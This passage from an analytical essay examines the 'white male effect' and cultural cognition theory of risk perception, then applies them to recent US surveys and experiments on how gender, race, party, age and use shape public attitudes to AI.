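The researchers chose two further topics to test whether the theory worked outside environmental policy. They asked eight questions about guns, covering accidents at home, self-defence, crime and gun laws. White men again saw the least danger, but they disagreed among themselves more than any other group. White male hierarchical individualists averaged 2.05 and white male egalitarian communitarians averaged 3.05, with higher scores meaning more perceived danger. Black male egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73, so they considered guns less dangerous than white men with the same worldview did. A fixed tendency among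 white men to see less danger can't explain that reversal.

On guns, adding worldview raised the variation explained from 27% to 40%, by far its largest contribution on any of the three topics. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the gun questions include "I favor stronger gun control laws" and the individualism scale includes complaints about government interference. The regression is therefore partly predicting one opinion about government from another. The marker for hierarchical white men did not remove the gender gap on guns. That gap became statistically insignificant only when Kahan and colleagues added a second marker, for individualist men of every race.

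Abortion is the more demanding test of whether people dismiss dangers that threaten their own status and accept those that threaten a rival's. If they do, the pattern should not be limited to white men. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical women to see the most danger in abortion, because they gain status from motherhood and legal abortion seems to devalue it. The interviewers asked whether "women who get abortions are putting their health in danger".

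The hierarchical groups, which had been least worried about the environment and guns, were the most worried about abortion. White women who were hierarchical communitarians averaged 3.03, compared with 2.77 for white men with the same worldview. Among white egalitarians, men and women didn't differ significantly. These results fit the prediction about gender.

The prediction about race failed. Black respondents saw more danger in abortion than others did, and controlling for worldview did not reduce that difference. Kahan and colleagues later found in the data that Black egalitarians held more traditional views about gender than other egalitarians did. They suggested that some Black Americans adopt conservative positions on family life to counter racist stereotypes, but called this explanation conjectural. Because they proposed it after seeing the result, it needs to be tested in a new survey.

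Another weakness of the abortion question is that someone who opposes abortion may express disapproval by agreeing that it is dangerous, without having any view about medical complications. The researchers would then have counted a moral judgement as risk perception.

### Conservative white men and climate change

Sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap looked for the same pattern using a simpler measure, political ideology. In *Cool dudes* (2011), they used ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 to compare conservative white men with all other American adults. The conservative white men were more likely to deny climate change on all five questions, and the difference was larger among those who said they understood global warming very well. The difference remained after they controlled for the separate effects of being conservative, white and male, so the combination predicted denial beyond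 what the three traits predicted separately.

McCright and Dunlap interpreted denial as a way for a group to protect its identity and justify a social system that benefits it. Krange, Kaltenborn and Hultman (2019) followed their suggestion to look outside the United States, and in *Cool dudes in Norway* reported a similar pattern among conservative Norwegian men. If the explanation is right, it does not depend on American racial history alone.

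The Cultural Cognition Project surveyed this question again in April and May 2013. White men who were hierarchical individualists, less than a sixth of the population, were again much less worried about climate change than everyone else. But they were more worried about restrictions on handguns, environmental regulation, the decriminalisation of marijuana and privately owned drones. They were as unconcerned about childhood vaccines as other Americans and shared the general concern about genetically modified food.

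These results are hard to explain if the men are simply fearless. They also show how much the white male effect depends on which hazards a survey asks about. The 1992–93 survey asked about nuclear power and pesticides, and one about gun laws, regulation and drones might have found a group of unusually fearful white men. The cultural theory predicts some of these results better than others. It directly predicts the fear of gun restrictions, but Kahan presented the result on drones as a partly solved mystery.

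### How much worldview explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long objected that worldviews explain little of the variation in risk perception. Kahan and colleagues say that worldview raised the explanatory power of their environmental model by nearly 30%, a relative increase from 21% to 27%, or six percentage points. The gain was 13 points for guns and three for abortion. The small gains for the environment and abortion give Sjöberg's objection some support.

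Kahan replies that many early studies used versions of Dake's scales, whose items often correlated poorly with one another, and that a noisy scale makes any real relationship look weaker. Critics had translated the items into Swedish or Portuguese and found that they predicted little. Kahan thought this test was unfair, because a statement about "welfare cheats" that makes sense in Ohio may mean nothing in Stockholm. He expects that his own scales would also do badly in translation, and recommends that researchers write new items for each country.

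Better measurement seems to help only to a limited extent. Much of the newer scales' advantage in reliability comes from their length, and older scales with a similar number of items are about as reliable. *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other* tested both kinds of scale on the same Americans. The two kinds agreed only moderately, and both predicted judgements of risk moderately well.

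A stronger reply is that a factor can explain little about individuals and still explain a difference between groups. Being a white man or not accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the 1992–93 ratings, so an explanation of that gap doesn't need to account for more than that. Six points is substantial by this standard. Hierarchy was also the strongest predictor in the environmental model, ahead of party, age and gender. Sjöberg's objection is still decisive when the goal is to predict what a particular person fears, since the full model left 73% of the variation unexplained.

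### Political attitudes in the worldview scales

Another objection, from the psychologist Sander van der Linden, is that the scales contain political attitudes and so partly assume the result. The individualism scale includes "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". A person who thinks pollution is harmless has an obvious reason to agree, so it is unsurprising that people who agree are less worried about pollution.

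The Cultural Cognition Project (2011) replies that the statements are only indicators of a disposition nobody can observe directly, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. On this view, an opinion about regulation and a low risk rating are both signs of the same outlook, and the first doesn't cause the second. The Project also found that worldview is only modestly correlated with party and ideology. The average hierarchical individualist is a Republican-leaning independent who identifies as slightly conservative.

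Worldview also predicted environmental ratings when the model included ideology and party. The coefficient for conservatism fell from −0.19 to −0.06 when the worldview scales were added. The comparison favoured worldview, though, because the researchers measured it with 32 statements and ideology with a single question. A long questionnaire will usually predict better than a short one, even if both measure the same thing.

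The objection is most serious where the statements mention race and gender. The hierarchy scale asks whether discrimination against minorities is still a serious problem, whether the women's rights movement has gone too far, and whether whites now face as much discrimination as Blacks. Black respondents and women may answer these questions differently because of what has happened to them. A scale built from such answers will absorb some of the effect of being Black or female, so the race coefficient will shrink whether or not people's preferred social order causes the gap.

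The survey therefore can't distinguish Kahan and colleagues' explanation from the one based on vulnerability. A Black woman who has experienced a lot of discrimination would probably score high on Satterfield and colleagues' measure of vulnerability and low on Kahan's measure of hierarchy. Either variable would then appear to explain her concern about pollution. To separate the two explanations, a survey would need worldview questions that don't mention race or gender, as well as direct questions about discrimination.

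If people's risk ratings partly express their view of the ideal society, regulators have to decide how far to defer to those ratings. Kahan and colleagues raise this dispute without taking a side.

### Cause and effect

The survey can't show whether worldview or risk perception came first, a problem it shares with the research on vulnerability. Suppose a woman's son develops asthma and she blames a nearby refinery. She may conclude that the government should regulate industry more strictly, which would move her answers towards the communitarian end of the scale. Her fear of pollution would have changed her worldview, but the survey would record the same correlation as if her worldview had caused the fear. Upbringing, religion or the views of friends could also shape both worldview and risk perception.

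*Laws of Cultural Cognition and the Cultural Cognition of Law* reports that worldview explained people's positions on gun control better than race, gender, region, ideology or party, and concludes that culture is "prior to facts" in that debate. Predictive strength alone doesn't show whether culture comes first, because an effect can predict its cause just as well as the reverse.

The psychological mechanism is also an inference. The 2005 draft attributes the white male effect to "cultural status anxiety", the fear that one's group is losing respect. The substantially revised version, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007), attributes it to identity-protective cognition, meaning that people resist evidence that threatens the standing of a group they belong to. The two ideas are similar, but the change of emphasis shows that the data only loosely constrain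 the explanation. The interviewers didn't measure status anxiety or observe anyone responding to evidence, which researchers have since tried to do in experiments on cultural cognition.

Some cultural theorists doubt that individuals have stable worldviews. Steve Rayner argued that people take their outlook from the institution they are in, so the same person might think like a hierarchist at the office and an egalitarian at a community meeting. A telephone survey reaches each person in only one setting and would miss the change. Kahan thinks Rayner is wrong, but he has described how to test the idea. Researchers would measure the worldviews of different institutions, move people between them at random, and see whether their risk perceptions change. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this.

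## What surveys show about AI

The older surveys asked about hazards that Americans had had decades to take sides on, such as nuclear waste, guns and pollution. ChatGPT reached the public only in November 2022. Surveys about AI can therefore show whether the same groups differ in the same way over a technology that is still new to most people.

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. *The gender gap in AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the answers by gender, and *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports them by race.

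| Group | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 36% | 22% | 30% | 12% |
| Women | 43% | 11% | 31% | 15% |
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

Women are more negative about AI than men, as they were about most hazards in the older surveys. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain this gap well, because the gap remained after women had nearly caught up with men in chatbot use. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot, and by 2026, 50% and 47% had. Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27%, compared with 20% of women).

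Worry may also affect men's and women's behaviour differently. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed British government surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people concerned about AI's effects on society, and it exceeded 45 percentage points among some young, digitally skilled people with high concern. The wider gap could reflect a difference in risk attitude, or women may have meant something stronger than men did when they gave the same answer about their concern.

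The racial gap has reversed since 1992–93, when white people rated hazards as less risky than nonwhite people did, and white men gave the lowest ratings. White adults are now the group most negative about AI, while Asian adults are the only group with more positive than negative answers. Asian adults are also more likely to use chatbots (70%, compared with 46% of white adults), and Gottfried and colleagues found that they stood out even after accounting for gender, age, income and education.

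Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect AI to have a negative effect, but they were no more likely to expect a positive one. More of them said they were not sure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 49% of white adults and 43% of Black adults expected a negative effect, which narrows the gap from eight points to six. Age may explain some of the remaining gap, because white Americans are older on average and older people are more worried on some questions.

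### Impact and danger

Pew asked about AI's overall effect, which combines benefits with risks. A person who expects AI both to cure diseases and to cause disasters might answer "equally both", and so might a person who expects little of either.

An earlier Pew survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely than people with no education beyond high school to rate the risks as high (61% against 51%), and also more likely to rate the benefits as high (33% against 20%). Yet fewer of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (43% against 54%). A survey that asked only about concern would have wrongly suggested that the less educated group saw more risk.

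The same may be true of race. In the June 2025 survey, 52% of white adults and 51% of Black adults were more concerned than excited about AI. But Black adults were more worried that people would miss chances to improve their lives because they were too reluctant to use it. Among Black adults, 26% had little or no concern about this, compared with 47% of white adults.

Something like the older racial pattern reappears when surveys ask about particular harms. In a 2024 Pew survey used by Rafe and colleagues, Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to be extremely concerned about each of six harms: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, false information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites 2023 research by Beets and colleagues in which Black respondents tended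 to be more concerned than white respondents about AI increasing discrimination based on health risks. In the same research, women worried more than men about robotic nurses.

Black Americans may see more danger in AI than white Americans do but be less negative about it overall, because they also see more to gain. Testing this would require asking the same people about specific dangers and benefits, and reporting the answers to both by race.

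### Whether white men still stand out

The white male effect concerns race and gender together, but the two Pew reports give results for each separately. Their percentages still limit the possible figures for race and gender combined. About 62% of American adults are white, and the overall results imply that about 35% of nonwhite adults gave a negative answer.

White men were probably not the least negative group on this question, although sampling error means they could have been by a small margin. If 34% of white men were negative, about 39% of nonwhite men would have to be negative for men as a whole to average 36%. Only about 31% of nonwhite women could then be negative, because the average for all nonwhite adults was 35%, so nonwhite women would be less negative than white men. A figure below 34% for white men would widen that gap, and a figure above 36% would make nonwhite men less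 negative than white men.

The positive answers are less conclusive. White men could still be the group most likely to expect AI to do good, if about 23% of them and only about 7% of white women expect this. The gap between men and women may also be larger among white people than among nonwhite people.

The closest to a direct comparison comes from Fox News (2026), which asked 1,005 registered voters whether AI had personally helped or harmed them. A third of nonwhite women said it had harmed them, compared with 20% of all voters. That result resembles the high ratings nonwhite women gave in the 1997–98 hazard survey, but the Fox News question was about past experience. The poll also probably included fewer than 200 nonwhite women, so the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. In the same poll, white voters were more likely than nonwhite voters to say AI was moving too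 fast.

### How much say people have

One explanation of the older results was that white men saw less danger in technologies because they had more control over them and gained more from them. If that is right, the groups who feel they have the least control over AI should be the most negative about it, and white people should feel they have the most control.

The first prediction fits the survey results on race fairly well, but the second fails. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked people how much say they thought they had over whether a doctor or other provider used AI in their healthcare. According to Pew's *White adults are more likely than other racial and ethnic groups*, 60% of white adults said they had little or none, compared with 43% of Black adults, 42% of Asian adults and 40% of Hispanic adults. Kennedy and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier when they asked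 about control over AI in people's lives generally.

White adults therefore feel the least control over AI and are also the most negative about it. This fits the idea that people dislike risks that others impose on them, but it contradicts the assumption that white Americans feel more in charge. People can have power without feeling in control, and those who are used to being consulted may be quicker to notice when nobody asks them. Age probably matters too, since 74% of people aged 65 and over in the 2025 survey said they had little or no control over AI in their lives, compared with 42% of people under 30.

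Power explains the gender gap less well. In the 2025 survey, 57% of both men and women said they had little or no control, yet women were more concerned, by 55% to 45%. Felt control therefore can't explain the difference in concern.

In the 1997–98 survey, people who often felt discriminated against rated every hazard as riskier. The World Risk Poll, a global survey, found a weaker relationship for AI. In its report *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI*, discrimination was linked more to having an opinion about AI than to having a negative one. People who had experienced discrimination were slightly more likely than others to think AI would mostly harm people in their country (35% compared with 32%), but also slightly more likely to think it would mostly help (35% compared with 33%).

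### Party and age

Early surveys found that conservatives worried more about AI than liberals did. Cultural cognition research would lead us to expect conservatives and individualists to worry less, since AI's dangers are a reason to regulate business. In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019 by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, after controlling for other characteristics. Men also supported it more than women, while white and nonwhite respondents did not differ. Rafe and colleagues cite several later studies in which conservatives were more apprehensive.

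By June 2025, similar shares of Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, 2025). In 2026 polls that asked different questions, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including people who were somewhat concerned narrowed the gap to 89% versus 78%. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 53% of Republican voters had a favourable view of AI and 61% of Democratic voters had an unfavourable one.

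These polls asked different questions at different times, so they can't show exactly when or how far the parties moved. They do show that political identity had no fixed relationship with views of AI. If worldview shapes those views, it may do so only after politicians and commentators have made clear which position belongs to which group. Not every question has become partisan. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, and of men and women, expected AI to widen the income gap.

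The effect of age depends even more on the question. The table compares people under 30 with people 65 and over, except in the last row, where Quinnipiac compared people born in 1997–2008 with those born in 1928–1945.

| View of AI | Youngest | Oldest | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about it in daily life | 47% | 56% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| It will make people worse at thinking creatively | 61% | 42% | Kennedy and colleagues |
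| It will increase income inequality | 54% | 33% | Fox News |
| It will reduce the number of jobs | 81% | 57% | Quinnipiac University |

Older people are more uneasy about AI in general, while young people expect more damage from it in the areas that affect their own futures. Young people may expect more harm to jobs because they have most of their working lives ahead of them. Older people may not remain the more uneasy group. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly half of adults under 30 said in a 2026 survey that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall.

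### Differences between countries

Differences between countries can be as large as those between American groups. Kelley and colleagues (2021), cited in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was common in richer countries such as Australia and France, while people in developing countries such as India and Nigeria were more often excited. These national differences might explain part of the American racial gap, since many Asian and Hispanic Americans were born abroad, but testing this would require comparing immigrants with US-born people of the same background.

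Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether culture explained differences in how people responded to ChatGPT, using 3.8 million tweets posted from 117 countries in the two months after its launch. People in individualist countries joined the discussion earlier and were more negative. The researchers had expected them to join earlier, but also to be more positive. Positive tweets were less common in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty.

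Occupation also mattered. People in jobs that involve programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and be positive, whereas people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical over time mainly because sceptics joined it, and early users rarely changed their minds. Twitter users are an unusual group in any country, and the culture scores are national averages, so a country's high score is little evidence that its individualists are the ones complaining. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the American research on individual worldviews.

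### Experts and the public

People who work on AI see less risk in it than the public does. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge possible developments over the next ten years, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of the 71 developments for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

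The public also gave risk more weight relative to benefit than the experts did. By the study's estimates, risk ratings predicted people's overall verdicts half as strongly as benefit ratings did among the public, and a third as strongly among the experts. A member of the public and an expert could therefore agree about both the risk and the benefit and still reach opposite verdicts.

Unlike a gamble, the survey did not hold probabilities fixed, so these weights may reflect more than risk attitudes. An expert may give risk less weight because she expects somebody to fix the problem before it does much harm. The 2024 study predates many of the systems people now use, so the size of the gap may have changed.

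Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people relaxed about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70%, while attitudes became more negative. Experts may differ from other knowledgeable people because optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI or because experts benefit more from its success, but these surveys can't separate the two explanations.

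Pew Research Center notes that women are more negative than men about AI, among both AI experts and teenagers. This resembles the older finding that women physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did, and it again counts against ignorance as the cause of the gender gap. It also means that experts' views as a group depend partly on how many of them are men. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, respondents thought AI design took the views of men and white adults into account better than those of other groups. This makes it even more striking that white adults feel they have little say over AI.

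### Types of people

Demographic averages can hide groups of people who share an outlook but have little else in common. Rafe and colleagues looked for such groups with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers without using their race, gender or age. The table shows the four profiles they found.

| Profile | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six harms | AI for important decisions |
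| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned | 79% distrust it |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned | 68% distrust it |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned | 46% distrust it |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | No typical answer | 38% trust it |

The researchers describe the profiles as different in kind, but three of them differ mainly by one step on the scale of concern. Those three may be parts of a continuous range, like the 246 low-rating white men in the 1992–93 survey. Statistical fit kept improving up to seven profiles, the largest number tested. The researchers chose four partly because additional profiles were very small or hard to interpret.

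Men's lower average concern comes mostly from a relaxed minority, those in the AI Ambivalent profile. Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, equivalent to a rise from 15% to 26%, but they were not significantly less likely to be in Extreme Alarm. Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds than white respondents of being AI Ambivalent, so this minority was not especially white.

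Rafe and colleagues also interpret their results as support for the cultural theory of risk, because people who worried more about AI worried more about dangerous driving too. But the survey did not measure worldview, and the theory predicts that people will fear some things and dismiss others. A general tendency to worry, or a habit of choosing the end of every scale, would produce the same correlation.

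Koçak and colleagues studied disagreements between podcast guests about AI and human extinction. They traced only 11% of the basic disagreements to values, and most of the rest to causes and forecasts. They say that explanations based on worldview would not have predicted this. But the central claim of cultural cognition is that differences in values lead people to disagree about facts, and this process would produce disagreements over whether AI will escape human control. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to measure the guests' worldviews separately from their arguments.

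### Variation within groups

These differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within each group. We can use the published percentages from Pew's February 2026 survey to calculate the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave different answers about society, with answers sorted into negative, positive and neither.

| Pair | Chance of different answers |
| --- | --- |
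| Two women | 59% |
| Two men | 65% |
| A woman and a man | 63% |
| Two white adults | 62% |
| A white adult and a Black adult | 62% |
| A white adult and an Asian adult | 66% |

Two men are slightly more likely to disagree than a man and a woman are. Knowing that one person is Black and the other is white barely helps predict whether they will agree.

If a negative answer is scored as −1, a positive one as 1 and anything else as 0, gender accounts for just under 2% of the variation in the answers, and race for about the same. In the 1992–93 survey, whether someone was a white man accounted for about 11%. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the older figure came from an average of 25 answers, which cancels out much of the random error in any single one. But the profiles of Rafe and colleagues, which rest on nine answers, were also hard to predict. Ten characteristics, including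 race, gender, age, party and education, improved the predictions by only 0.025 on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. Rafe and colleagues also summarise a 2020 survey of 2,700 Americans by Bao and colleagues, which sorted people into five types and found that demographics did little to separate them.

Concern about AI differs more by how often people use it than by gender or race. In June 2025, 42% of people who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it least. This 20-point gap is twice the gap between men and women and four times the largest gap between racial groups. Using AI may reduce worry, or worried people may avoid AI, and we can't tell which from the survey. Either way, a company that recruited raters in the right proportions by race and gender, but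 only from heavy users of AI, would get a group noticeably less worried than the public.

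## Experiments on why groups judge risk differently

Surveys show which groups worry more about AI, but several causes can produce the same answers. In an experiment, researchers change one factor at a time, such as the probability of a good outcome, and see whether the difference between the groups' answers grows.

### Guaranteed and uncertain job gains

The survey that asked people to choose between a sure $1,000 and a gamble also included an experiment. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from an online panel in November 2023, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026 as *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*. Women's agreement that AI's risks outweigh its benefits averaged 4.87 out of 10, and men's averaged 4.38. Women's average was therefore 11% higher, which Northeastern Global News incorrectly describes as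 women being 11% more likely to think the risks greater. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint, so women, like men, leaned slightly towards disagreeing that the risks outweigh the benefits.

Respondents in the experiment read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the stated probability that the company would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported the plan about equally. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of five and men's 2.98, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for government regulation changed with the stated probability, while men's barely changed.

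The result at 100% counts against several explanations. If women simply disliked AI more, trusted employers less or cared more about harms other than lost jobs, they should have been less supportive even when the jobs were guaranteed. Different forecasts are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers told everyone the probability. Respondents may not have fully believed the stated probability, but there is no obvious reason why women would doubt a 30% chance more than a guarantee.

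Magistro attributes the gap to "aversion to uncertainty". The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a lower probability of job gains makes the outcome worse on average as well as less certain. People with more to lose would withdraw their support faster even if they didn't mind uncertainty.

Suppose a net job gain is worth 10 to everyone, while a net loss is worth −10 to a man and −20 to a woman, because her job is easier to automate. When the gain is guaranteed, both value the plan at 10. When its probability is 30%, the man values the plan at (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 10) = −4, and the woman at (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 20) = −11. Although the two have the same risk attitude, a gap appears between their valuations as the odds get worse, as in the experiment.

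Women's jobs seem more exposed to generative AI. In high-income countries, the most exposed jobs, many of them clerical, make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to International Labour Organization figures cited in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, also found that exposure to language models was higher in occupations where most workers are women, though exposure to AI more broadly was concentrated in occupations where most are men. These measures estimate how much AI could affect a job, not whether the job will be lost.

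Two changes to the experiment would help separate risk attitude from exposure. Researchers could compare a guaranteed gain of 100 jobs with an even chance of 200 or none, which changes the uncertainty but not the average. They could also lower the probability of a net gain to zero, making a loss certain. With no uncertainty, a gap between groups caused only by risk attitude should close again, whereas a gap caused by exposure should be at its widest.

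### Men and women who took the gamble

Borwein and colleagues also compared people by their answer to the $1,000 question. Men and women who chose the gamble rated AI's risks about the same, and the gender gap appeared only among those who took the guaranteed money.

This connects the gap to risk attitude, but the higher share of risk-averse women doesn't fully explain why women were more worried. If it did, risk-averse men and risk-averse women would have given similar ratings, and they didn't. The question may be too crude, because it puts someone who would choose the gamble over a sure $900 in the same category as someone who would settle for a sure $500. If more women than men would settle for the $500, the "risk-averse" women are more cautious on average than the "risk-averse" men.

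Exposure could also explain the remaining difference. The researchers measured it mainly by education, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily, and used occupation in further analyses. People without degrees were more worried, but women were more worried than men with the same level of education. That comparison treats a woman with a degree in a personnel job and a man with a degree in an engineering job as equally exposed. The researchers also could not assign people to be cautious or highly exposed, so this part of the study has the same limits as any other survey.

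### How the choice of gamble affects the gender gap

*Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (Nelson 2012) reanalyzed data from 28 published articles to measure how large the differences were and how much men's and women's answers overlapped. The results were more mixed than the usual summary suggests, though many economists treat women's greater risk aversion as an established fact. Nelson (2013) also disputed a well-known review by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, which had claimed that investment experiments gave strong evidence of this difference.

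The gender gap depends heavily on the task. The table gives three estimates, in standard deviations, collected in *Safe options and gender differences in risk attitudes* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2023). The last column converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. With no gender difference, the chance would be 50%.

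| Task | What people choose | Gender gap | Chance that the woman is more cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eckel and Grossman | One of five even-odds gambles, from a sure $16 to $48 or nothing | 0.46 | 63% |
| Holt and Laury | A safer or a riskier gamble, ten times, as the odds of the better prize rise | 0.17 | 55% |
| Bomb task | How many boxes to collect when one of them hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings | 0.01 | 50% |

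The Holt and Laury estimate draws on the largest of these sets of data. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, obtained the original data from 54 published studies with about 7,000 participants. Fewer than a tenth of the studies showed a significant gender difference on their own. The pooled data did show one, but of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Most of the studies had used the task for other purposes and never reported results by gender, so a review of published gender comparisons would have missed them.

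Filippin and Crosetto noticed that the tasks with large gaps between men and women let people choose a sure amount and used gambles with fixed 50–50 odds. The $1,000 question used by Borwein and colleagues has both features, so it may show a larger gap than another gambling question would.

Crosetto and Filippin later tested the first feature, the presence of a safe option, in a laboratory in Jena, Germany, with 1,085 participants. They added a sure amount to two of the tasks and removed it from the third, keeping the tasks otherwise as similar as possible. In one round of the Holt and Laury task, for instance, they replaced a gamble between €4 and €3.20 with a sure €3.70. The change significantly affected the gender gap in two of the three tasks. When the researchers put all three on a common scale, the effects pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant. A safe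 option probably explains only part of the variation between tasks.

Mistakes can also look like caution. Suppose a child would prefer the gamble in eight of ten choices but gets bored and answers at random. She will pick it about five times and seem more risk-averse than she is. If girls and boys guess at different rates, researchers will mistake that difference for a gender gap in risk attitude. *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which economists modelled such errors in the choices of 2,204 Chinese schoolchildren aged 10 and 11. They concluded that girls were not inherently more risk-averse, and that any gender difference depended on the size of the reward. Adults probably guess less, so the correction may matter less for them.

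Women are therefore slightly more cautious than men on some gambles and hardly different on others. Even on the task with the largest gap, assuming that the woman in a mixed pair was more cautious would be wrong more than a third of the time.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Experiments on worldview test another possibility, that people disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) chose a technology that most Americans knew little about and asked more than 1,800 people whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Some answered without further information, while others first read a short paragraph about possible benefits and another about possible risks.

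Among people who had read nothing, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians did not differ significantly. Reading the same paragraphs made the two groups differ sharply, with hierarchical individualists seeing more benefit and egalitarian communitarians seeing more risk.

This is a stronger result than a correlation between worldview and fear of pollution. People who had barely heard of nanotechnology couldn't have formed their worldview because of their opinion about it, and the researchers decided who read the paragraphs. But we can't tell from the experiment why the readers diverged. They may have resisted evidence that threatened their group, as the theory of identity-protective cognition predicts. They may also have compared nanotechnology with older technologies they already disagreed about. A reader who thinks the chemical industry hid the dangers of pesticides has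 a reason to take the paragraph about risks more seriously.

### Judging who is an expert

People who all want to follow the science can still disagree about a danger if they trust different experts. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) invented scientists with credentials such as doctorates and posts at leading universities. Each wrote about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. They kept the scientist's credentials the same, varied whether he described the danger as high or low, and asked participants whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

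People were much more likely to accept the scientist as an expert when his conclusion fitted their worldview. On climate change, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians differed by tens of percentage points in how often they accepted him, and the gap reversed when he took the opposite position. If people decide who counts as an expert this way in everyday life, each side will sincerely believe that most experts agree with it.

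An earlier experiment varied who made the arguments instead of what they said. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan and colleagues gave people arguments for and against vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. They attributed the arguments to invented academics whose photographs and book titles suggested particular worldviews. Readers with different worldviews moved further apart when each academic took the side people would expect from someone with those values. The division shrank when the researchers swapped the academics, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their values. Since the arguments stayed the same, the difference must have come from who seemed to be making them.

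### Disagreement without bias

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that most experiments of this kind can't distinguish people who bend the evidence to reach a conclusion they want from people who only want to be right but start from different beliefs or trust different sources.

Northside and Southside can illustrate the second type. Suppose a new inspector examines the symptom checker and announces that it is safe. Before the announcement, Northside put the chance that it was safe at 80%, and Southside put it at 20%. Both towns think the inspector is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If she is competent, her verdicts are right 90% of the time, and if she is incompetent, they are right 50% of the time.

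For Northside, a competent inspector would say "safe" with a probability of (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74, and an incompetent one with a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is competent is now 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. For Southside, a competent inspector would say "safe" with a probability of (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26, so the chance falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. The towns now disagree about whether she is an expert, much like the participants who judged the invented scientists, although both towns followed the rules of probability exactly.

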